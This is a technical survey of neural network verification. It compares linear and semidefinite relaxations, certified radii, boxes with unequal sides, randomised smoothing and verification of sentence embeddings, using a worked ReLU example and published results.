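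### From a ball to a box

The running example, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), goes through both stages. In the maximum-norm ball of radius ε around (0.5, 0), both pre-activations are 0.5 at the centre and vary by up to 2ε either way, so both neurons stay stable until ε reaches 0.25. Up to that radius, f equals 2x₁ throughout the ball, and the computed maximum of 1 + 2ε is exact.

Beyond 0.25, the limits are l = 0.5 − 2ε and u = 0.5 + 2ε, and x₂ cancels when we add the two upper lines:

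f ≤ (0.5 + 2ε)(2x₁ − 1 + 4ε)/(4ε).

The largest x₁ in the ball is 0.5 + ε, so the second bracket is 6ε and the bound is 1.5(0.5 + 2ε) = 0.75 + 3ε. The true maximum is still 1 + 2ε, so the gap is ε − 0.25.

At ε = 0.5, the ball covers a quarter of the domain, and the computed maximum is 2.25, while the true maximum is 2. Each neuron's error at the kink is 0.375, so the sum in Anderson's theorem is 0.75, three times the actual gap of 0.25. The sum overestimates the gap here because the maximum lies along the edge x₁ = 1, where the pre-activations are well away from zero.

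The gap keeps growing with ε, but the ratio of the computed maximum to the true one levels off. It is 1 up to ε = 0.25, 1.125 at ε = 0.5 and 1.25 at ε = 1, and it approaches 1.5. That is also the ratio on the whole domain [−1, 1]², where the bound is 3 and the true maximum is 2. The ratio generally levels off in ReLU networks because, without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. On a very large region, the biases and the position of the centre hardly matter, so the true and computed maximums both grow in proportion to ε. The limiting ratio depends on the network's weights, depth and number of inputs.

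### How errors compound with depth

In a deeper network, the error in one layer widens the limits of the next. Wider limits make more neurons unstable and raise the upper lines of neurons that were already unstable. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives a small example, a network with no biases and two inputs, x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 3. The first hidden layer computes h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂). The second computes g₁ = ReLU(4h₁ − 2h₂) and g₂ = ReLU(2h₁ + h₂), and the output is −2g₁ + g₂.

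The output's true range is about [−33, 18.9]. Interval arithmetic gives [−56, 32]. Back-substitution from the output gives [−42, 24.3] when the limits on the hidden units come from interval arithmetic and the lower bounding lines have slope 0.

A single loose limit causes most of the error in the lower bound. Interval arithmetic puts 4h₁ − 2h₂ between −36 and 28. Reaching 28 would require h₁ = 7 and h₂ = 0, but h₁ is 7 only at the corner (2, 3), where h₂ is 6. The true upper limit is 22. Replacing 28 with 22 lowers that neuron's upper line, and the same back-substitution then gives −34.6 instead of −42. Of the 9 units between −42 and the true minimum, the loose limit accounts for about 7.4 and the straight lines for 1.6. Marzari and colleagues get a similar figure, −34.4, by estimating the hidden limits from 10,000 random inputs, but their guarantee is then statistical rather than a proof.

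Depth doesn't always loosen the bound this way. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) restricts the signs of the weights so that raising an input never lowers any neuron within the same part of the network. One corner of the box then produces every neuron's upper limit at once, so interval arithmetic includes no impossible combinations. On these networks, alpha-CROWN's tightness ratio, for which lower is better, stayed at or below 1.004 at every depth tried. The looseness therefore compounds with depth because different neurons need different inputs to reach their limits, and ordinary training does nothing to prevent this.

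### Measurements at two radii

In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the bound and the true value at two radii on the same network, a handwritten-digit classifier with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. The bound is on the smallest margin by which the correct label beats another label, and an exact or near-exact solver computes the true value. The figures are averages over ten images.

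| Method | Gap at radius 0.01 | Gap at radius 0.1 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 2.57 | 68.0 | 26 times |
| CROWN | 0.472 | 42.7 | 91 times |
| alpha-CROWN | 0.467 | 35.5 | 76 times |

The gaps for CROWN and alpha-CROWN grew much more than the tenfold expected if they were proportional to the radius. This fits the formula for a single neuron, whose error starts from zero and rises steeply once r passes |z₀|. Alpha-CROWN's gap rose from about 7 per cent of the true margin to 500 per cent, so at the larger radius its bound would prove almost nothing about these images. Optimising the slopes reduced CROWN's gap by 1 per cent at the small radius and 17 per cent at the large one. Better slopes therefore help more on larger regions, but not nearly enough to undo the loosening.

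Exact methods get slower for the same reason. The solver that Li and colleagues used for comparison assigns an on–off variable to each unstable neuron, and their number grows with the radius. At radius 0.1, the solver took an average of 161 seconds per digit. On a network for small colour photographs, with two layers of 256 neurons, its running time rose almost exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, and many of the 100 cases reached the 2,500-second time limit.

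A radius of 0.1 still covers only a small part of an image network's domain. Most of the evidence about regions as large as the data comes from a study with far fewer inputs.

### When the region is not a perturbation

Soletskyi and Dalrymple (2024), in *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds*, start from control problems. Showing that a controller keeps a system safe typically requires proving something about every state in the safe region, for instance that a Lyapunov function, which acts as a kind of energy for the system, does not increase at any of those states. They argue that such a region is too large to treat as a small perturbation of its centre. In their view, linear bounds over it are too loose, and the leading verifiers' remedy, dividing the problem into parts (branch and bound), takes exponentially more computation as the number of dimensions grows. They propose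 a tighter bound that takes longer to compute.

The test problem keeps the large region but leaves out the control system. The data lie on two concentric spheres in d dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a network must tell which sphere a point is on. A negative output means the point is on the inner sphere. The safety requirement is that the output is at most 0 over the whole ball of radius 1, so that the network never misclassifies a point on the inner sphere. In the box version, two concentric cubes with half-sides 1 and 1.3 replace the spheres.

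The requirement covers only one class because a convex bound over the outer sphere also holds for everything inside it. Requiring positive outputs on the outer sphere would therefore force positive outputs on the inner sphere too.

### The semidefinite relaxation

The tighter bound comes from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. They begin with an exact description of the ReLU: h = max(z, 0) holds precisely when

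h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0.

The last condition forces h to be either 0 or z, and the other two select the larger. A linear program can't handle the last condition because it contains products of variables. If the vector v contains 1, all the inputs and all the ReLU outputs, then the matrix P = vvᵀ contains the product of every pair of entries in v. Each condition on the network is then linear in the entries of P. For example, the input limits l ≤ x ≤ u become x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

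The problem is now hard because P must come from a single vector. The relaxation replaces this requirement with a weaker one, that P be positive semidefinite, meaning that wᵀPw ≥ 0 for every vector w. Maximising a linear function of such a matrix under linear constraints is called a semidefinite program, and solvers can handle it in polynomial time. Every real run of the network gives a P that satisfies the relaxed constraints, so the maximum is an upper bound on the output.

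In geometric terms, each variable becomes a vector, products become dot products, and the number 1 becomes a unit vector e. The value of a variable is its dot product with e. The condition h(h − z) = 0 makes the vector h perpendicular to h − z, so h lies on a sphere that has z as a diameter. The value of h is therefore at most (z·e + |z|)/2, where |z| is the length of z.

Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the relaxation with the same two neurons as the running example, so we can compute its bound by hand. Over [−1, 1]², x₁ and x₂ become vectors of length at most 1, and the output is at most

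x₁·e + (|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|)/2.

The first term is at most 1. The squares of the two lengths add up to at most 4, so the average of the lengths is at most √2. The bound is therefore 1 + √2, or about 2.41, whereas linear relaxation gives 3. The bound is tighter because it treats the neurons jointly. Linear relaxation allows each neuron its full error regardless of the other, but here the lengths for x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ can't both reach their maximum at once.

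For the ball around (0.5, 0), the same calculation gives 0.5 + ε + √((0.5 + ε)² + ε²).

| Region | True maximum | Interval arithmetic | Linear relaxation | Semidefinite relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 around (0.5, 0) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.208 |
| ε = 0.25 around (0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.541 |
| ε = 0.5 around (0.5, 0) | 2 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.118 |
| Whole domain, [−1, 1]² | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.414 |

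Linear relaxation is tighter up to a radius of about 0.31, and the semidefinite relaxation is tighter beyond it. On small balls, linear relaxation benefits from using information about which neurons are stable, which this form of the semidefinite program does not use. For a single unstable ReLU, the semidefinite error at the kink is √(|l|u)/2, which is at least as large as the linear error, |l|u/(|l| + u), and equals it only when |l| = u.

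On digit classifiers at ε = 0.1, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the linear program did badly when many neurons were unstable, meaning that they switched between on and off within the ball. In one network with 500 hidden neurons, 20 per cent were unstable for a typical image. The linear program failed to certify 22 per cent of the images, and the semidefinite program failed on 20 per cent. In another network of the same size, 75 per cent of the neurons were unstable. The linear program failed on 97 per cent of the images, while the semidefinite program still failed on 20 per cent. The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the linear program.

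### The gap experiments

Soletskyi and Dalrymple compared the semidefinite bound with alpha-CROWN over the Euclidean ball and the cube, both centred on the origin with ε = 1. They varied the number of inputs d and gave each hidden layer 3d neurons. For each setting they made ten networks and measured the gap both with random weights and after ordinary training towards 95 per cent accuracy.

Alpha-CROWN's gap was about ten times the semidefinite gap in almost every case. Both gaps followed a rough power law in network size. The semidefinite gap barely grew with d over the ball and grew more slowly than d over the cube. Training widened both gaps considerably, so results on random networks probably make both methods look tighter than they are on trained networks.

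These comparisons estimate the true maximum with a gradient search from 256 random starting points. The search may fall short of the maximum, which would make the gap look larger than it is. It came very close to the exact value on small networks but may do worse on bigger ones. On the photograph classifier in *E-Globe*, a gradient search missed the true extreme by 0.2 on average at radius 0.03. But this error affects both methods equally and can't explain a tenfold difference between them.

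They also tested whether four verifiers that divide the problem into parts (Marabou, MN-BaB, PyRAT and alpha,beta-CROWN) could prove bounds as good as the semidefinite one over the cube. All four began to have difficulty on random networks with 10 to 20 inputs and neurons per layer, so they conjecture that any method combining branching with linear bounds that take little compute to calculate has the same limitation.

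### Why linear bounds grow faster with dimension

Two theorems about random networks support the experiments. Both apply in the limit where the number of inputs d and the width h of the hidden layers grow in a fixed ratio. Over a cube of half-side ε, the semidefinite bound is at most of order ε√d. For networks with one hidden layer and no biases, Soletskyi and Dalrymple prove that the linear program and alpha-CROWN give bounds at least of order εd.

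The linear result follows from the error formula. The first-layer weights are uniform between −1/√d and 1/√d, so their absolute values average 1/(2√d), and each pre-activation has half-width

r = ε · d · 1/(2√d) = ε√d/2.

The centre is the origin and there are no biases, so z₀ = 0 and every neuron has the full error of r/2 = ε√d/4. The output weights are uniform between −1/√h and 1/√h, and the positive ones add up to about √h/4. Multiplying the two gives

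ε√(dh)/16,

which is of order εd when h is proportional to d. This is the constant term of the linear bound, so the bound can't be lower, whichever slopes alpha-CROWN chooses for the lower lines. At the origin itself the network outputs exactly 0.

The true maximum over the cube grows only like ε√d. The network's average slope in each input is of order 1/√d, so moving all d inputs by ε, each in the direction that raises the output, raises it by about ε√d. The semidefinite bound grows at the same rate, while the linear bound is too large by a factor that grows like √d.

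With h = 3d, the proof gives a semidefinite bound of at most about 0.91ε√d and a linear bound above 0.108εd, so the semidefinite bound is guaranteed to be lower only for networks with about 71 or more inputs. The theorems do not explain the advantage measured at smaller sizes.

Soletskyi and Dalrymple expect linear bounds to be looser still for deeper networks but do not prove it. In interval arithmetic, a pre-activation between −r and r gives a ReLU output between 0 and r, an interval of half-width r/2. The absolute weights into each neuron of the next layer add up to about √h/2, so the half-width becomes r√h/4. Each layer therefore multiplies the half-width by 2.5 if h is 100 and by 10 if h is 1,600, although the real layer can lengthen a vector of activations by a factor of at most about 1.15.

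### Size and dimension

These results show the effect of dimension but little about the effect of the region's size, even though ε appears in them. The linear theorem assumes no biases and a region centred on the origin, so multiplying ε by ten multiplies both the true maximum and the linear bound by ten. Relative to the true maximum, the bound is therefore exactly as loose over a cube of half-side 0.001 as over one of half-side 1. The gap experiments don't test the effect of size either, because they keep ε at 1 and vary d.

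Soletskyi and Dalrymple suggest that their results also explain why linear bounds work well for adversarial robustness, where ε is very small. A small ε does make the absolute error small. But z₀ is not zero around a data point, so the bound there can be exact, and the theorem does not cover that case.

If the centre moves away from the origin in the same random networks, so that each of its coordinates is about 1 in absolute value, a typical neuron has |z₀| of about 0.58. Since r is still ε√d/2, the neuron becomes unstable at an ε of about 1.15/√d, which is 0.36 with 10 inputs and 0.04 with 784. With more inputs, the bound starts to loosen at a smaller radius and also ends up looser. Trained networks have different weights, so these radii are only a rough guide to them.

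The printed proof also needs a correction for the Euclidean ball. The theorem gives the linear bounds order εd there too, but the proof first encloses the ball in a cube and computes the range of each pre-activation over that cube. The dual norm gives the exact range. The Euclidean length of a row of weights is about 1/√3, so r is ε/√3 instead of ε√d/2. The constant term then becomes

(√h/4) · ε/(2√3) = ε√h/(8√3),

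which is of order ε√d. The rest of the linear bound is only of order ε, so the whole bound has order ε√d. The semidefinite bound over the ball is of order ε for a network without biases, so it still wins in high dimensions, but by a factor of order √d and not d.

Linear methods still have a loss of order √d because they put a box around the set of pre-activations, even if they compute each side exactly. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) separates this geometric loss from the loss caused by the lines that bound each ReLU. With optimised slopes, alpha-CROWN bounds a weighted sum of ReLUs exactly over a box of pre-activations. But if the pre-activations form an n-dimensional ball, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. A similar loss occurs over a cube of inputs, as in interval arithmetic.

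### Verification times

Soletskyi and Dalrymple also trained networks to satisfy the safety requirement. Their training method minimises the classification error while keeping an upper bound from the dual of the semidefinite program at or below 0. It alternates between improving the dual solution and slightly changing the weights. The bound computed during training is imprecise, so they recompute it afterwards with a standard solver.

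This worked for the Euclidean ball with up to 40 inputs. Each network has two hidden layers, and the table gives the time to verify it after training.

| Inputs | Neurons per hidden layer | Accuracy | Semidefinite bound | alpha,beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0.918 | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| 8 | 24 | 0.934 | 3 s | 106 s |
| 10 | 30 | 0.969 | 2.4 s | 7,484 s |
| 20 | 60 | 0.930 | 10.4 s | not finished |
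| 40 | 120 | 0.918 | 163 s | not finished |

From 5 to 10 inputs, alpha,beta-CROWN's running time rose almost 19,000-fold, or about sevenfold for each added input. It did not finish on any network with more than 10 inputs. The networks also had six more hidden neurons for each added input, so the growth reflects the size of the whole network, not just the input dimension.

The comparison favours the semidefinite method. The training selected networks on which the semidefinite bound is tight, and no network was trained similarly for linear bounds. All the runs also used one Apple M2 Pro chip, although alpha,beta-CROWN gets much of its speed from large graphics processors. If the time kept growing sevenfold with each added input, faster hardware would move the limit by a few inputs. Training for linear bounds might change the result more.

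Ordinary training did not help either alpha-CROWN or the semidefinite bound. A classifier with a perfect score could still have counterexamples in the ball. When a classifier had a perfect score and no counterexamples there, its weights were so large that neither method could prove it safe.

### Why training failed on boxes

When cubes replaced spheres, accuracy fell quickly as the number of inputs grew. The best safe network had an accuracy of 0.986 with 2 inputs, 0.881 with 3, 0.825 with 4 and 0.617 with 5, even though training ran much longer than was needed for spheres. The two classes are equally common, so a network that always answers "inner" meets the safety requirement with an accuracy of 0.5. Soletskyi and Dalrymple suspect that the semidefinite bound is too imprecise over a cube to guide training, since its gap there grows with the number of inputs.

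The task itself is not hard, because a suitable network can be written down for any number of inputs. The network has two neurons for each input, ReLU(xᵢ − 1) and ReLU(−xᵢ − 1), and its output is the sum of all the neurons' outputs minus 0.1. No pre-activation is positive inside the inner cube, so the output there is −0.1. On the outer cube at least one coordinate is 1.3 or −1.3, so the output is at least 0.2. This network classifies every point correctly, and interval arithmetic proves it safe with no relaxation gap, because every neuron is stable over the inner cube.

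The semidefinite program can't prove the same network safe. It sets no limits on the hidden neurons, so it allows nonzero values even though these neurons are always off. In the geometric picture, xᵢ can be a unit vector perpendicular to e, and each of its two neurons then reaches (√2 − 1)/2. The computed maximum is therefore at least 0.41d − 0.1, which is positive for every d.

The original formulation by Raghunathan and colleagues also uses interval arithmetic to limit the outputs of every hidden layer except the last. That makes no difference to this network, which has one hidden layer, but the networks in the training experiments had two. If we add a second hidden layer that copies the first, the original formulation forces every first-layer output to 0 and proves the network safe with an exact bound, while the version without these limits still fails. Raghunathan and colleagues report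 that, on digit images, the version without these limits failed in more than 90 per cent of cases. The missing limits may therefore partly explain the failure on cubes, and training with them restored would test this.

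## How large a region can be certified: equal and unequal sides

Bounds loosen as a region grows, so any method can prove a property only up to some size of region. For an ε-ball around a chosen centre, that size is the certified radius, the largest ε at which the computed bound still proves the property. Giving each input its own half-width can increase the certified region's volume, sometimes enormously, but the larger region may not contain the ball.

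### Searching for a radius

The usual search is bisection. It starts with one ε that passes and one that fails, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half of the interval in which the result changes. Ten tests narrow the interval about a thousandfold.

Suppose the running example, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), must satisfy f ≤ 2 around the point (0.5, 0). The computed upper bound on f over a ball of radius ε is 0.75 + 3ε once ε exceeds 0.25. A binary search for the largest radius that passes starts with 0.25, which passes with a bound of 1.5, and 0.5, which fails with 2.25. Then 0.375 passes with 1.875, 0.4375 fails with 2.0625, and the search converges to 5/12, or about 0.417. The network never exceeds 2 anywhere in its domain, so this limit comes from the looseness of the bound, and the certified radius depends on the bounding method as well as the network.

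### Why one sensitive input limits equal sides

A linear function shows what equal sides cost. Suppose a·x lies m below its permitted maximum at the centre of a box with half-widths rᵢ. By the concretisation formula, for which *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) gives a proof, the function can rise by |a₁|r₁ + … + |aₙ|rₙ, so the requirement holds as long as this sum is at most m. With equal sides, the largest half-width is

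ε = m/(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

If the coefficients are 10 and 1 and the margin m is 11, then ε is 1. The first input uses 10 of the 11 units, while the second could move much further and use little of the margin.

The box with the largest volume gives every input an equal share of the margin, because a product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is greatest when they are all equal. Its half-widths are rᵢ = m/(n|aᵢ|), or 0.55 and 5.5 in the example. Their product is 3.025, compared with 1 for the square. The gain grows as the coefficients become more unequal.

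The gain from unequal sides also depends on whether the bound distinguishes between inputs. The simplest bound in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) starts with the output at the centre of the box and adds the distance to a corner multiplied by a Lipschitz constant, which is the most the output can change per unit of distance. For a box with half-widths r₁, …, rₙ, that distance is √(r₁² + … + rₙ²), which treats all inputs alike. Among boxes with the same corner distance, the cube has the largest volume, so unequal sides gain nothing under this bound.

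### Maximising the volume

*On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, 2019) looks for the box around a data point with the largest product of half-widths in which the correct label provably scores highest everywhere. It maximises the sum of the logarithms of the half-widths, which has the same solution as maximising the product and is easier to handle numerically.

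Bisection works for a single ε, but an image of 784 pixels has 784 half-widths to choose, so Liu and colleagues use gradients. They apply backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in training, to the closed-form bound. This gives the effect of each half-width on each output limit, including the indirect effect through the lines around the ReLUs. They use parallel lines, whose slopes have a simple formula, and take the tighter of the linear and interval limits at every layer.

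To enforce the requirement they use an augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a cost to the objective for each label whose score comes too close to that of the correct one. Each round has two steps:

1. Adjust the half-widths by gradient descent, with the costs held fixed.
2. Update the cost for each label according to how far its requirement is from holding.

If a requirement still fails after the last round, the method shrinks the whole box by 1 per cent at a time until every requirement holds. The final test uses an ordinary sound bound, so the resulting box is certified even if the optimisation missed a larger one.

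The requirement as written compares a lower bound on the correct label's score with separate upper bounds on the other labels' scores. Directly bounding the difference between the correct label's score and each other score would be tighter, and would probably enlarge both the regions with equal sides and those with unequal sides.

In the running example, let r₁ and r₂ be the half-widths around (0.5, 0), and let s be their sum. For s above 0.5, adding the two upper lines gives

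f ≤ (0.5 + s)(r₁ + s)/s.

With r₁ = 1/3 and r₂ = 2/3, the right-hand side is 1.5 × 4/3 = 2, so this box passes. The product of its half-widths is 0.222, which is 28 per cent more than the 0.174 for the square with half-width 5/12. The side along x₂ can be longer because x₂ cancels when we add the lines, so widening that side loosens the bound only through the limits of the pre-activations. The best half-widths for this bound are about 0.29 and 0.78, with a product of 0.228. A perfect bound would allow 0.5 and 1, with a product of 0.5, so improving the bound would gain more here than reshaping the box.

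The larger box does not contain the square, because 1/3 is less than 5/12. For example, a change of 0.4 in x₁ alone stays inside the square but leaves the box. Lengthening either side of the square pushes the bound above 2, so no larger box that contains the square passes. But both proofs hold, so a user can rely on the union of the two boxes.

### The gains on images

Liu and colleagues tested networks with three hidden layers on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and colour photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They trained one version of each network normally and another on adversarial examples, which changed each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The figures below are averages over test images. For boxes with unequal sides, the half-width given is the geometric mean over all pixels, which is the half-width of a cube with the same volume.

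| Data | Neurons per layer | Normal: equal | Normal: unequal | Robust: equal | Robust: unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 0.0295 | 0.0349 | 0.0692 | 0.1678 |
| MNIST | 300 | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 0.0507 | 0.1404 |
| MNIST | 500 | 0.0319 | 0.0360 | 0.0436 | 0.1167 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,024 | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 0.0208 | 0.0306 |
| SVHN | 1,024 | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 0.0054 | 0.0281 |

On the normally trained digit and clothing networks, the typical side grew by only 5 to 18 per cent. It grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8 on the robust digit networks and 5.2 on the robust house-number network. The gains in volume are far larger because the ratio is multiplied once for every pixel. In a 784-dimensional box, a gain of 5 per cent per side multiplies the volume by about 10¹⁷, and a factor of 2.4 per side by about 10²⁹⁸. The ratio per side better shows how much further a typical pixel can move.

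Liu and colleagues attribute the larger gains for robust networks to the fact that these networks rely on fewer pixels. For one digit, some half-widths in the robust network reached 0.4, four times the largest change used in training. When a robust network distinguished a 1 from a 7, the half-widths were small where a 7 has its horizontal stroke and large along the vertical stroke that both digits share.

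The shape of the box also changes little from one image to another. In the digit network with 300 neurons per layer, the average cosine similarity between the half-widths for two test images was 0.977 after normal training and 0.996 after robust training. For two random sets of positive half-widths, the average would be about 0.75. In the linear example too, the margin m varies with the centre but the proportions of the best box do not. A shape found for one image is therefore a good starting point for the next.

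Some of this volume lies outside the input domain, because Liu and colleagues do not clip the boxes at fully black pixels. For such pixels, this does not change the ratio between the volumes of equal and unequal boxes. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, also measure unequal regions by volume but count only the part inside the cube of valid inputs. They must do this because their classifier discards some input directions, so its certified region is unbounded in those directions.

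### Ellipsoids from random noise

In *ANCER*, Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) call one certificate superior to another only if its region contains the other's, which is a stricter standard than having a larger volume. Their method maximises the region's volume while requiring it to contain the best region with equal sides.

They use randomised smoothing, which puts no lines around the ReLUs. It adds random noise to an input many times, averages the network's class probabilities, and answers with the most probable class. The averaging limits how fast the probabilities can change, so a clear lead at one input guarantees the same answer nearby. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of Gaussian noise in input i, and let p and q be the average probabilities of the leading class and the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every change δ that satisfies

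√(δ₁²/σ₁² + … + δₙ²/σₙ²) ≤ [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)]/2,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. This region is an ellipsoid. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.28, so noise levels of 0.5 and 1 give half-axes of 0.64 and 1.28.

In the running example, the containment rule would have ruled out any gain. It is less restrictive here because the noise is part of the classifier, so changing the noise levels also changes p and q. On a standard network for small photographs (CIFAR-10), the best equal noise level for each image gave an average certified radius of 1.12. With unequal noise, the largest ball inside the ellipsoid had an average radius of 1.45, and the geometric mean of the half-axes averaged 1.77. On ImageNet, which has much larger photographs, these figures were 1.23, 1.81 and 1.98. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 147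 seconds with unequal noise and 110 seconds with a single fixed noise level.

The program estimates p and q from a finite number of noisy copies, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The certificate also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. Choosing the noise separately for each input creates another problem, because two nearby inputs can have different classifiers that disagree where their certified regions overlap. Eiras and colleagues store every certified region and compare each new one with those already stored, so memory use and running time grow with the number of inputs processed. In their reported results, the classifier declines to answer when two regions overlap.

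### Boxes around sentences

Unlike the points near an image, which are all possible images, most points near a sentence's vector don't correspond to any sentence. Flinkow and colleagues note that a ball around one sentence's vector may contain no other valid sentence. A proof over such a ball is correct but may never apply to anything a user types.

In *NLP Verification*, Casadio and colleagues measure this problem on two tasks: recognising questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and recognising medical queries. They generate variants of each sentence by changing letters, changing words or rephrasing it. They rotate the coordinates to line up with the directions in which the sentences vary most, then, for each sentence, draw the smallest box containing its vector and those of its variants. The rotation makes the boxes smaller. They measure coverage by counting how many newly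 generated variants fall inside at least one box.

The table compares these boxes with cubes. ERAN uses linear relaxation, while Marabou is a complete verifier.

| Task and region | New sentences inside | Regions proved, ERAN | Regions proved, Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, cubes with ε = 0.005 | 1.95% | 88.67% | – |
| Robot, cubes with ε = 0.05 | 38.47% | 0.00% | 1.79% |
| Robot, boxes around word changes | 47.67% | 1.80% | 11.69% |
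| Medical, cubes with ε = 0.005 | 0.09% | 97.86% | – |
| Medical, cubes with ε = 0.05 | 28.49% | 5.00% | 37.96% |
| Medical, boxes around rephrasings | 28.74% | 50.09% | 61.57% |

The small cubes are easy to prove but contain very few new sentences (10 of 11,209 on the medical task). On that task, the boxes have 200 times the average volume of the larger cubes and contain about the same share of new sentences, yet ERAN proves ten times as many boxes as larger cubes. Whether a region can be proved therefore depends on the directions in which it extends as well as its size.

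Training on the worst points found inside the boxes helped further. Marabou's rate on the robot boxes rose to 45 per cent. On the medical boxes, ERAN proved 57 per cent, Marabou 82 per cent and alpha,beta-CROWN 88 per cent. Given enough time, a complete verifier such as Marabou should prove every box where the property holds, so it probably ran out of time on some.

The share of new sentences inside the boxes counts every box, whether or not a verifier proved it, so the 47.67 per cent on the robot task is not the share of new sentences with a guaranteed label. The test also favours the boxes, because the new sentences come from the same originals as the boxes and partly from the same kinds of changes.

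The label proved for a whole box can still be wrong for some inputs inside it. Casadio and colleagues had a chatbot rephrase a question about talking to a human, and one rephrasing was about whether the listener enjoys conversation, not about being a robot. If that rephrasing's vector falls inside the box, the network is guaranteed to mislabel it.

### Covering a region with many balls

Any union of certified regions is certified, so one can try to cover a large region with many small ones. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with balls whose radii are computed exactly instead of from a relaxed bound. An optimisation program finds the input nearest to each ball's centre that breaks the requirement, and the distance to that input is the radius. On a network that predicts power flows in a small electrical grid from three inputs, this gave a radius of 16.2 in the maximum norm,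 compared with 4.5 from a Lipschitz constant.

LEVIS-α looks for one large ball. It finds violating points on opposite sides of the centre, moves the centre to the average of those points and repeats. On the grid network, the final radius was three to nine times that of methods that kept the centre fixed. LEVIS-β collects many balls, moving outward from each one to find a centre for the next. Most of the balls it found were small and lay near the edge of the safe region.

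The faster solver used for image networks is guaranteed to find the nearest violating point only under certain conditions. On a network of 894 neurons, it took 1.3 seconds per digit, compared with 10.5 for the exact method, and its error was at most 0.004. But if it misses the nearest violating point, the radius comes out too large and the ball may contain a counterexample. A sound linear bound avoids this risk because it can only underestimate the radius.

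The number of balls needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. Take a domain with five inputs, each running from −1 to 1. A maximum-norm ball of radius 0.05 is a cube with side 0.1, so 20 of them fit along each side and covering the domain takes

20⁵ = 3.2 million.

Two inputs require 400 proofs, and ten require about 10¹³. If each proof took a millisecond, five inputs would take less than an hour and ten would take more than 300 years. Euclidean balls would require more proofs, because each ball has less volume than a cube of the same width and the balls must overlap to leave no gaps. Five inputs would need at least 19 million balls.

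The number of identical boxes needed to cover the domain is at least the domain's volume divided by the volume of one box, so the product of half-widths is a useful measure. Increasing that product by 28 per cent, as in the running example, cuts the minimum number of boxes by 22 per cent. If the network barely depends on one of the five inputs, so that each box can span that input's whole range, the count falls from 3.2 million to 160,000. Dividing the domain only where a bound fails can also reduce the count.

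Covering the domain this way is infeasible for images. Most balls that LEVIS-β found for digits had radii below 0.07. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, one such ball fills less than 10⁻⁶⁶⁸ of the domain.

### Applying a certificate to a new input

A certificate around a data point applies to a new input only if that input falls inside the certified region, which has to be checked. In the running example, the input (0.9, 0.1) differs from the centre by 0.4 and 0.1, so it lies only in the square, while (0.6, 0.6) lies only in the longer box. Both certificates guarantee f ≤ 2. The input (−0.5, 0) lies in neither region, so neither certificate bounds its output, even though that output is 0. A single bound over the whole domain covers all three inputs without any check, but the bound that linear relaxation proves is weaker, f ≤ 3.

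A certified region around a labelled example guarantees that the classifier gives any new input inside it the same label as the example. The same holds for a union of balls if the input lies in any one of them. With randomised smoothing, the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and has a small chance of error. None of these proofs can establish that the new input really belongs to the same class as the example, so the label may still be wrong.

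One can also compute a new region around the unseen input. This shows that small changes to the input would not alter the network's answer, but a network can be just as stable when its answer is wrong. For a controller with a fixed safety threshold, correctness does not depend on a label. If a bound on the output over the whole domain stays below the threshold, every permitted reading is safe, including those far from any data point.

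## Tighter relaxations without dividing the box

Over the running example's domain, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) never exceeds 2, but linear relaxation proves only f ≤ 3. Tightening the bound without changing the network or the box requires a closer description of the ReLUs. Some descriptions still give a formula for the bound, while others need an optimiser, a program that searches for the best value, and can take hundreds of times as long.

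### Optimising the slopes

CROWN picks the slope α of each lower line to minimize the area between the upper and lower lines, regardless of how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output. Its successor, alpha-CROWN, computes the bound by back-substitution, finds how the bound changes with each slope, adjusts all the slopes slightly to tighten it, and repeats. Every pass uses the same formula and gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time.

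The small network from Marzari and colleagues, with x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 3, shows how much the slope can matter. Its first layer computes h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂), and the next layer needs an upper limit for 4h₁ − 2h₂. Using the upper line for h₁ and a lower line of slope α for h₂ gives

4h₁ − 2h₂ ≤ (7/3)(2x₁ + x₂ + 5) − 2α(4x₂ − 3x₁).

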